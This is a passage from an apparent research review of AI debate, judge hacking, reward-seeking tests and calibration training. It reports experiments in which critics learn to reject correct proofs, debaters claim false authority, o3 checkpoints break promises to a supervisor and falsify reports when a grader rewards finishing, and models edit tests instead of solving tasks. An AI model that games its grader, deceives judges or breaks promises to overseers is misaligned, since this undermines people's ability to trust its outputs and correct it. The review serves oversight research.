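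A side experiment suggests that knowing the truth and getting a judge to accept it are different skills. Kenton and colleagues trained Bob with the answer key while keeping Alice fixed. Bob learned to tell right from wrong when rewarded for Bob's own verdict on each solution, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy to learn from.

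They also found that rewards from the judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from checked answers did. They attribute this to the judge having much the same weaknesses on every problem, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a model can learn how to impress a judge from relatively few examples and apply what it learned to any problem.

### Critics that overpower the judge

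Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, ran a similar experiment with less reassuring results. One copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model proposed solutions to competition maths problems, and another criticised them. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer could reply to the criticism before the critic gave the final response.

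After about 50 training steps in that version, the judge became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything, typically claiming that the proposal "fails to meet the standard of a complete proof". In the longer debates, the critic would agree with the solution at first, then denounce it in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. A stronger judge also became less accurate, but more slowly and to a lesser extent.

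Even so, the proposer's solutions kept improving, and with the weak judge they ended up better than those from consultancy. A harsh judge's verdicts can still be useful for training because each solution is compared with others to the same problem. If the judge accepts 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the right ones still score higher on average. As Wells and colleagues point out, a developer who only wants the solutions might therefore tolerate a dishonest critic. But the critic has to be honest if the developer wants to use the judge's verdicts or show the critiques to people.

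The plots come from a single random seed, and the researchers say they worked harder on the debate prompts than on the consultancy ones. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model had nearly mastered these problems before training, which they think is why the researchers capped the length of its reasoning. But in both experiments, the critic's reward depended only on whether the solution lost, and the critic learned to attack right and wrong solutions alike. The experiments differ in how much these attacks swayed the judge. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time.

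The critic may not need training. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, imitated training by sampling several answers and keeping the one that did best. Improving the proposer against a fixed critic worked about as well as improving both, and extra rounds reduced exploitation of the judge where it occurred. In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, however, debates with a fixed critic did no better than training without one. Reinforcement learning can develop new tricks that a fixed critic can't adapt to, whereas best-of-N sampling can only select behaviour the model already shows.

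Having an opponent may also matter more than what the opponent argues. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the judge's choices got worse under consultancy as the AI became more capable, but not under debate. However, debate did only slightly better than a method with no opponent, which combined the judge's verdicts on randomly masked versions of the image. The post concludes that the opponent mostly stopped the AI from exploiting the judge and did little to help the judge work out the truth.

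### People and AI models as judges

All the judges in these training experiments were AI models. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people about scientific and technical developments that few of them knew well. Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. About half the participants held a false belief about the general topic. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed, for instance, will probably also believe that American policy in the 1970s supported only early research into them.

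Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Consultancy with the same model left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before, 48.8% after) but made people more confident. We would expect this if a single persuasive adviser convinces people whether or not it is right.

The improvement with debate is less impressive than it looks, because the group began below chance. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. If all of them had dropped their first answer and guessed at random, about 46 would have been right, which would account for about half of the gain. And 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than chance. The consultancy group started near 50%, so random guessing would not have raised its score. The debates evidently made some people doubt false beliefs, but the evidence that they led people to the truth is weaker.

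The judgements people were most confident in after a debate were more likely to be right. In a larger pool that included participants who later discussed the debate in groups, 61% of judgements were right. Among judgements made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, though only 28% of all judgements were that confident. A developer could train on the confident judgements alone, after checking that confidence isn't simply a response to the debaters' tone.

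AI judges usually knew the answer beforehand, and debate had mixed effects on them:

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. If a judge would already answer correctly, a good argument for the wrong answer can only make it do worse, so an auditor should always record the judge's answer without the debate.

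Carro and colleagues also gave AI judges false beliefs through the system prompt. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons, so these figures may partly reflect how each model handles conflicting instructions.

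Their human experiment builds on one by Rahman and colleagues (2025), who also compared judges with mainstream and sceptical beliefs. Carro and colleagues report that people gained less from debate in the earlier experiment, where they started out more accurate. The results for AI judges differ more between the two experiments. Rahman and colleagues' AI judges did better with debate than with consultancy, and those that played a human persona outperformed both people and the AI judges without one. In the newer experiment, the AI judges with assigned beliefs were about as accurate as people. How a researcher gives an AI judge its beliefs can apparently change the conclusion about debate, which is a reason to be wary of using AI judges in place of human raters.

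### Strategies that claim authority

In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved debate strategies to see which styles win. Each strategy was a prompt telling a Qwen 2.5 model how to argue. They began with 35 prompts in seven categories, including Rationality ("You use logical deduction to win debates"), Authority and Deception. Debaters using these prompts argued over questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. The researchers rated the strategies with Elo, the rating system used in chess. In each of 20 generations, they dropped the lower-rated half of each category and had a language model write new variants of the rest.

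In the run described in detail, Rationality led until Deception overtook it in the last two generations, so Authority finished third at best. But Authority's starting prompts included "You're god" and "You're the big brother of your opponent", so its rank is weak evidence about ordinary claims of expertise.

Those claims appeared in the Deception category, which started with prompts such as "You lie", "You invent data" and "You overemphasize things like your qualifications". In the lineage that Reedi and colleagues print, "You invent data" had the lowest rating at the start and was gone by generation 5. By generation 20, all five prompts told the debater to present itself as a leading authority or expert, and most also told it to stress a broad consensus. One possible reason is that the opponent had read the same story and could expose invented data, but couldn't check the other debater's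 qualifications. If so, debate protects least against claims the opponent can't check, such as credentials.

When two copies of the same strategy debated each other, the judge was also right more often if the strategy had a high Elo score, with a correlation of 0.89. This fits the idea that advantages from presentation cancel out when both sides have them. However, the correlation comes from a run with only ten questions, and it includes a category called Inept Persuasion, in which the researchers deliberately kept the worst strategies. Those strategies lose debates and confuse judges, so they could account for much of the correlation. The correlation among competent strategies alone would be more informative. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception.

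The truth may also have an edge for a more basic reason. An earlier paper by Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that AI debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. This helps the true side if a model's beliefs are mostly right, but it helps the false side on questions where the model is mistaken. The advantage might also shrink if training rewards a model for winning from whichever side it is assigned, as the training by Arnesen and colleagues did.

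### Shared errors and juries

Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's systematic errors. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists prior beliefs, limited attention and cognitive biases as likely sources of such errors in people. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* that these errors could let dishonest debaters win. In a recursive debate, the players break a claim into smaller ones until the judge can decide one directly. A dishonest debater can steer the argument towards small claims that the judge tends to get wrong. A judge's average accuracy is a poor measure of this risk, because the debater doesn't choose claims at random.

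They suggest that diverse juries might help, since a majority vote is more accurate when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 70% of the time and make mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time, but if they all make the same mistakes, that stays at 70% however many judges there are.

Carro and colleagues tested several kinds of jury. When they combined people's separate answers by majority vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they weighted the votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They calculated these figures from answers already collected in other conditions, so the figures don't independently confirm that debate works. Having people discuss the debate with each other added nothing.

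Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When every judge on a panel was a copy of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion mostly led judges to join the majority. In panels of seven such judges, those who were outvoted but right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were outvoted and wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of mixed models, outvoted judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the benefit may not come from using different models. Forcing panels of three Claude judges to agree made them less accurate.

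Separate votes from several different judges are the safest choice for an auditor who can use only one kind of jury. They also preserve disagreements between the judges, which show where a debater might be exploiting one judge's weakness.

### What to log in each debate

A judge's overall accuracy can stay the same while one player learns to exploit it. As Elasky and colleagues note in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, consultancy can make judges more inclined to agree with whoever proposed the answer, and raw accuracy hides the direction of such mistakes. In this invented example, a judge sees 50 right and 50 wrong solutions before training and after each of two training runs:

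| | Before training | After run 1 | After run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted | 40 | 49 | 31 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| MCC | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Win rate of wrong solutions | 20% | 38% | 2% |

In run 1, the proposer has learned to persuade the judge to accept wrong solutions. In run 2, the critic has learned to persuade the judge to reject right ones, as in Wells and colleagues' experiment. Overall accuracy doesn't show either change, and the MCC even improves slightly. The log should therefore record accuracy separately for right and wrong solutions. In debates between two answers, it should also break accuracy down by which answer the judge favoured beforehand and by speaking order, since Carro and colleagues' 2025 paper found that the second speaker can have an advantage.

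As with the false positive rate in the previous section, the auditor should compare the win rate of wrong answers only on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

Cue counts are most informative when the auditor keeps them separate for each player and each round. A critic that agrees in its first turn and attacks in its last will look moderate if the auditor averages the turns. Besides the four sober cues, the auditor should count length, bold type, capitals, declarations of confidence and any text in which a debater speaks for the judge, because the debaters in these experiments used all of them. Claims of expertise should have a separate count, since an opponent can rarely disprove them.

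If a cue becomes more common among debaters who win wrong verdicts, the auditor can edit it out of one side's turns and have new judges decide the same debates. Editing both sides would hide the cue's effect if it had helped both equally. A text search will catch quotations that don't appear in the opponent's turn, so the judge doesn't need to check for them.

An auditor can also insert false objections to right answers, writing a calm and an emphatic version of each with the same content. A judge that verifies critiques will reject both. If the judge accepts only one, the auditor has learned which tone that judge rewards.

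## Checking whether a model aims at its grader

A model can learn the tone its judge rewards without any concept of a judge. In the previous section's maths experiment, the policy learned to write "Bob can't find flaws" in its own solutions. It may have worked out that such comments would sway the judge. Or it may have written one by chance, scored well, and become slightly more likely to write another. The transcripts would look similar in both cases.

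If the comments spread by chance and reward alone, they are a habit. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how training can spread traits that the reward doesn't target. They arrive at a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes from one generation to the next. In its simplest form, where each answer's probability grows in proportion to its reward, it gives

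change in share of hedged answers = covariance of hedging and reward / average reward

Suppose 30% of answers contain a hedge and receive an average reward of 0.6, while the rest average 0.5. The covariance between hedging and reward is 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.021 and the overall average reward is 0.53, so one round of training raises the share of hedged answers from 30% to about 34%. The increase is the same whether the grader rewards the hedges themselves or the hedged answers happened to contain better arithmetic. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked how traits changed in models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm.

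In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues study the alternative, which they call reward-seeking. A model is reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. In a simple example from their short version, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but the model answered 4 after a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers.

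### Why good behaviour doesn't settle it

A model that hedges out of habit in an audit will probably hedge with customers too, at least on similar questions. But if a model aims at its grader, how it answers in an audit is poor evidence of how it answers elsewhere.

A reward-seeking model can behave well. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) describes a model that could cheat on a programming task by hard-coding the answers to the tests, but doesn't because it expects a grader to notice. Conversely, a model can exploit its reward without knowing what a reward is, as the well-known AI player in a boat-racing game did when it spun in circles collecting points. A reward-seeking model might hedge on exactly the right answers because it expects graders to check its calibration. It would pass the tests in the earlier sections, but might stop hedging once it expected a different grader.

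Reading a model's reasoning catches some cases of aiming at the grader but misses others. In tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. They also cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Such monitors can also fail, as the probe did in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment.

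### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The obvious test, telling a model what its grader prefers and seeing whether it complies, is weakened because models often suspect they are being tested and respond as they think the tester wants. Højmark and colleagues therefore put the information into the model by further training, so that it acts like background knowledge.

The researchers had a language model write about 4,600 documents for each preference they wanted to teach, including news articles, internal memos and academic papers. In one set of documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to Python code that uses list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list. In another, users prefer the longer for-loop. They trained one copy of the model on both sets, and a second copy on two sets with the preferences swapped. None of the documents shows an AI model complying with a preference,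 because the copies might simply imitate that behavior.

Both copies then do the same tasks, and the measure is

grader gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

where R is the share of solutions that use comprehensions. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. A gap of zero could mean that it ignores both parties or gives them equal weight.

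The opposing preference is needed because a model that only wants to serve users might otherwise assume that they like whatever the grader likes. A model made a similar assumption in early trials, where the documents covered one party at a time. The researchers had trained it to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law required comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and wrote comprehensions.

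To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's weak training, and note that gpt-oss-120b already favoured the grader before they modified it. A single positive gap therefore doesn't show that a particular stage of training caused it.

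### What changed during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They set four parties against each other in every possible pair: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU law. They also used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors or stopping at them. This required training 36 copies of each checkpoint, which they tested on 14 sets of coding tasks.

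As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other three. The pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't simply becoming more responsive to anyone's wishes. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other sets.

Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. They taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. They taught the other copy the reverse. In the test, the model needs a restricted tool to finish a coding task but has to promise a supervisor not to use it. The table shows how often each copy broke that promise. The last column gives the difference between the copies in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The researchers prefer this measure for their style tests because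 differences in percentage points tend to be small when rates are near 0 or 100%.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore changed little, and nearly all of the gap came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. An auditor who saw only that copy would have concluded that the model was fairly honest. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern, with a small gap at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

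Training that rewards cheating also increased the grader gap. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks until they learned to edit the tests instead of solving the problems. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood separately had the impression that the Kimi model learned to seek reward less strongly than the gpt-oss model.

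Each figure comes from a single round of training on documents. When the researchers repeated one such round five times with a smaller model and an earlier recipe, the results varied by four to six points, so chance is unlikely to explain a 78-point gap. A later checkpoint might also recall the documents more often because it absorbs them better or reasons for longer. Højmark and colleagues examined these explanations and found that none accounted for the trend.

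The bigger weakness is that the trend comes from one training run of one model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The attempt found no such effect. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have worked on Olmo. Højmark and colleagues, who had to revise their documents and training recipe many times, warn that a null result on a new model could mean either. It is reasonable to conclude that reinforcement learning can make a model aim at its grader, but not that it usually does.

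### Why training might favour guessing

Psychologists use the term "demand characteristics" for hints in an experiment that let participants guess its purpose and behave to suit it. Something similar could happen to language models. Pretraining exposes a model to text about reward models, RLHF and safety evaluations before anyone grades its first answer. In later training, the model may recognise such a situation and reason about what will score well. If the grader is imperfect, this reasoning can score higher than simply doing the task, so training reinforces it even if the model didn't want reward beforehand.

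Schoen and colleagues (2025) had already studied the earliest and latest of the four o3 checkpoints, and their results fit this account. The share of transcripts in which the model explicitly reasoned about being evaluated rose from 2.0% at the earliest checkpoint to 20.6% at the latest. If demand characteristics are the explanation, such reasoning should become rare in tasks that give no hint of grading, whereas a model with a hidden goal should keep pursuing it. We can't tell from the o3 results which explanation is right, because all the tasks resembled evaluations.

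The variety of training tasks may also matter. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 rounds of training. If they all use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced 1,000 times. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds of task, each such trick can be reinforced only ten times, while guessing what the grader will reward can still be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds.

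Meinke, who worked on both this paper and the o3 study, had earlier explored the idea with a toy model in *Physics of RL*. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more varied the training had to be for reward-seeking to take over. Plotted against reward-seeking's starting frequency on a log-log plot, the required variety was close to a straight line, so each tenfold drop in that frequency multiplied the required variety by about the same factor.

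Varied graders probably do more than varied topics to teach a model to adjust its sober manner to the grader. A calm, hedged style can be used on any subject, so if every grader likes it, the model can score as well by habit as by guessing what the grader prefers. But a reward model may penalise hedges on factual questions while human raters prefer them in moral disagreements. A model trained against both gets more reward if it can tell which one is grading it. It could also satisfy both by habit, hedging on moral questions and not on factual ones, so a difference between topics isn't evidence that it aims at the grader. To test for that, the auditor has to change what the model believes about the grader and keep the questions the same.

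### A proposed test for hedges

Højmark and colleagues didn't test tone, and no published study seems to have used their method on hedges, so what follows is a proposal.

The auditor writes documents in which the grader gives higher scores to hedged answers while users prefer blunt ones, and a second set with the preferences swapped. One copy of the model trains on each set. Both copies then answer the same questions, and the auditor compares how often they hedge. The design resembles the sycophancy test that attaches opposite opinions to one question, except that here the opinions belong to the grader. It should be run on checkpoints from before and after RLHF, because a model may lean towards the grader from the start. These results are invented:

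| Share of answers with a hedge | Grader prefers hedges, users blunt answers | Grader prefers blunt answers, users hedges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 21% | 19% | 2 points |
| After RLHF, if hedging is a habit | 41% | 39% | 2 points |
| After RLHF, if the model aims at its grader | 65% | 15% | 50 points |

The last two rows both average 40%, so an auditor who only counted hedges before and after training might see the same increase in both. With 300 questions per copy and hedging rates near 40%, the margin of error on the gap between copies is about eight points. Detecting a smaller gap requires more questions and several pairs of copies, because results also vary slightly between training runs.

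The auditor should report results separately for questions the model usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. A hedge is mostly a matter of style on the first kind, but on the second it warns the reader that the answer may be wrong. A model that drops that warning because the grader prefers blunt answers is giving up honesty for reward, much as the late o3 checkpoint did.

The auditor needs to check the copies' answers as well as their hedges. If one copy answers the disease question with "About 9%" and the other with "It's probably about 9%", they differ only in tone. But if the copy that expects a blunt grader writes "You almost certainly have it", its belief about tone has changed its answer. On questions without an answer key, such as whether to screen a whole population, the auditor can compare the two copies' recommendations. If both copies become less accurate than the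 original model, the extra training has probably damaged them, and the comparison is unreliable.

The questions should resemble those on which graders judged the model's tone. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as specific to particular kinds of input, and suggest that a model might follow simple rules of thumb in ordinary conversation but reason about graders in programming tasks. A large gap on code is therefore weak evidence about how the model behaves when it gives medical advice.

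An outside auditor who can't train the model can state the two preferences in the system prompt instead. The model may then respond to them simply because they look like instructions, so the auditor should also attribute the same preferences to a source with no power over the model's score, such as an invented style guide. If hedging shifts just as much for the style guide, the model is following any stated preference. If it shifts only for the grader, that is some evidence that the model is aiming at the grader. If it doesn't shift for either, the auditor learns little.

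The version with documents can also fail without the auditor noticing. Before interpreting a small gap, the auditor should ask each copy directly what the grader and users prefer, and check whether this knowledge ever appears in its reasoning on the test questions. Højmark and colleagues found that models could often recall the preferences when asked but didn't always use them in a task.

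## Changing the reward and what graders can check

Once an auditor finds that a model hedges in the wrong places, or that its grader overvalues a cue, the developer can reward stated confidence only when it is accurate, give the model better hedges to copy, retrain the reward model, or let graders find out more before they judge. The developer can also train the model to report its own faults.

### Rewarding confidence that matches quality

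Reward models penalise doubt expressed in numbers as well as in words. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took about 3,000 pairs of good and bad answers and made copies of each answer that differed only in an added line, such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2". One reward model gave a higher score to the high-confidence copy for 97% of the good answers and 94% of the bad ones.

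They propose two corrections, both named after PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm they use. PPO-M retrains the reward model. Each good answer and each bad answer appears twice, once with a random high confidence and once with a random low one, and the training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(good, high) − r(good, low)) − log σ(r(bad, low) − r(bad, high))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry formula. The loss falls when high confidence raises the score of a good answer and lowers the score of a bad one. After this training, the reward model preferred the high number for 64% of good answers and 38% of bad ones. It remained about as good at choosing between answers with no confidence line (82% correct, against 83% before).

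PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the confidence line, scores the bare answer and compares that score with a running average of recent ones:

reward = score + 2 × (score − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the average is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 when its stated confidence is 90% and 1.2 when it is 20%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.8 at 20%.

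Neither method needs an answer key, but both rely on the reward model to tell good answers from bad. If the reward model scores a wrong answer highly, PPO-C gives the policy extra reward for stating that answer confidently. PPO-C also gives the policy no incentive to state intermediate confidence. Its reward adjustment is linear in the stated confidence, so the policy maximizes its reward by stating 100% for answers that tend to score above the average and 0% for the rest.

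The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it reasoned before answering. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, after grouping answers by confidence. Separation is the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 means stated confidence is no better than guessing at telling them apart.

| | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
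|---|---|---|---|
| School maths: calibration error | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| School maths: separation | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Common-sense questions: calibration error | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Common-sense questions: separation | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Common misconceptions: calibration error | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Common misconceptions: separation | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Leng and colleagues emphasise the lower calibration error, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. But separation barely improved in maths and got worse on the other two sets, so much of the gain seems to come from lower confidence across the board, a numerical version of the blanket hedge. A model that is right 74% of the time and writes "Confidence: 74%" after every answer has zero calibration error, but that number doesn't help readers decide which answers to check.

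General quality changed little. On a benchmark of conversations scored out of 10, ordinary PPO got 8.00, PPO-M 8.05 and PPO-C 7.87. Scores tended to fall as more of the training prompts contained the same request for a confidence rating, so a developer should limit how many prompts include it.

### Scoring rules

With an answer key, a developer can reward honest confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and use the reward

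reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have used since 1950. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

If an answer has a chance p of being right, the average reward works out as

p² − (q − p)²

Suppose the model's answer to the disease question has a 60% chance of being right. Its average reward is 0.36 if it states 60%, 0.27 if it states 90%, and 0.35 if it states 50%. If the chance is 95%, the average reward is about 0.90 for stating 95% and only 0.70 for stating 50%. So a model that always states 50% loses little on hard questions but a lot on easy ones. When the model states the true chance, its average reward is that chance squared, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to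 be right.

A blanket hedge loses (q − p)², so the loss depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If the model had a 60% chance of being right on every training question, it could write "60%" every time and lose nothing. The training set should therefore mix easy and hard questions.

The size of the penalty matters too. If a developer doubled the squared term to make the model more careful, an honestly labelled answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08 on average, while deliberate nonsense labelled "0%" would earn 0. Damani and colleagues point out a similar problem with the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, whose penalty has no upper limit. When it is added to the correctness reward, an honestly labelled 60% answer earns −0.07 on average, which is again less than the nonsense would earn.

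Small changes in reward can also affect honesty. In one run in *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the share of honest verdicts fell from 79% to 19% between steps 20 and 40 of training. In three runs with one of the rewards about 15% larger, it never fell below 67%. Only one run used the lower reward, but a developer who changes a reward's size should still repeat the tests for honesty.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on 20,000 questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so the model often lacked the information it needed. They compared their reward with a reward for correctness alone.

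| | Correctness only | With the scoring rule |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of question: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Same kind of question: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Same kind of question: separation | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other datasets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Six other datasets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other datasets: separation | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Here separation improved along with calibration, so the stated confidence helped identify wrong answers. In a second run, on maths problems, calibration error fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

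An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other. Its outputs also grew from 92 tokens to 249 because it discussed its uncertainty before stating a number. Telling it to skip that discussion cut the length to 113 tokens but raised the calibration error on familiar questions to 0.09, which may be worthwhile for a busy product. In another variation, a short round of fine-tuning on example discussions before the maths training improved calibration but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 51% to 44%.

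The method depends on an accurate answer key. If an AI judge decides what counts as correct, a policy that can fool the judge gets the most reward by claiming to be certain. Both teams also measured confidence as a number that the model writes on request, so a developer who wants better hedges in ordinary answers needs to test those hedges separately or train them directly.

### Teaching a model when to hedge

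Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, write hedges into a model's own answers and fine-tune the model on the result. The procedure, called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, has five steps:

1. Sample ten answers to each question.
2. Split each answer into separate claims. (The researchers skipped this in their experiments, because nearly all the answers made a single claim.)
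3. For each claim, find the share of the other nine answers that don't contradict it.
4. Look up a hedge for that share. Above 90% it is "certain", from 55 to 70% "likely", from 30 to 40% "somewhat doubtful", and at 10% or below "impossible".
5. Have a language model work the hedge into the claim, and fine-tune on the new answers.

Suppose a model answers the disease question ten times, giving 9% six times and 90% four times. Each 9% answer matches five of the other nine, or 56%, so it becomes "It is likely that the chance is about 9%." Each 90% answer matches three of the other nine, or 33%, so it is labeled "somewhat doubtful".

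The researchers measured how closely the strength of the model's hedges matched its consistency, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. A 13-billion-parameter OLMo model scored 0.52 on trivia before the training, 0.58 when a prompt asked it to express uncertainty, and 0.78 after the training. Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points on three sets of questions. Preparing the data took 15 hours and the fine-tuning 2.5 hours on a single high-end graphics processor, so this correction takes less time and computing than many others.

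Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't stop a model from being confidently wrong. The wording of the hedges is another problem. A hedge can read "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director of Two of Us", but on the trivia test, 54% of the trained model's hedges used the stronger "impossible" or "almost impossible". When ten samples give ten different names, the table labels all of them impossible, although one may be right. A person in that position would say "My best guess is". The hedge matches how consistent the model's answers are but still misleads the reader, so a developer should choose phrases that suit a weak guess.

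Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used a similar method on Qwen3-8B, with hedged sentences written by commercial models. They converted the hedges in the model's answers to confidence scores and compared those with correctness. On one set of questions, calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.28 and separation rose from 0.50 to 0.73. On harder trivia, calibration error fell only from 0.78 to 0.76, while asking the original model to hedge when uncertain gave a lower error of 0.72.

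It therefore makes sense to try a prompt first. In Tao and colleagues' tests on the harder trivia, prompting cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.54 to 0.20 but left GPT-5's at 0.47. They also used people's ratings to train a small model that turns a hedged sentence into a confidence score. The model can score a whole benchmark in about a second at almost no cost, so an auditor could use it to track hedging throughout training.

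A company that can't retrain a model can rewrite the model's answers instead. The method in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the model's confidence in an answer and corrects the estimate using questions with known answers. It then looks up hedges that readers associate with the corrected figure and has a language model rewrite the answer with them. For example, if answers with an estimated confidence of 90% are right 70% of the time, the system looks for hedges that readers take to mean about 70%. The correction step accounts for whether answers are right, which Eikema and colleagues' method does not.

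In tests on five open models and three datasets, this reduced calibration error by up to 58%. It also reduced a measure of how surprised a reader would be to learn the truth by up to 66%. Both figures are relative reductions, and three small language models stood in for the readers. The version that worked best samples 20 answers to every question, which takes a lot of compute for a busy service. Rewriting also leaves the model unchanged, so if the reward still penalises hedges, further training will continue to discourage them.

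### Retraining a reward model without overcorrecting

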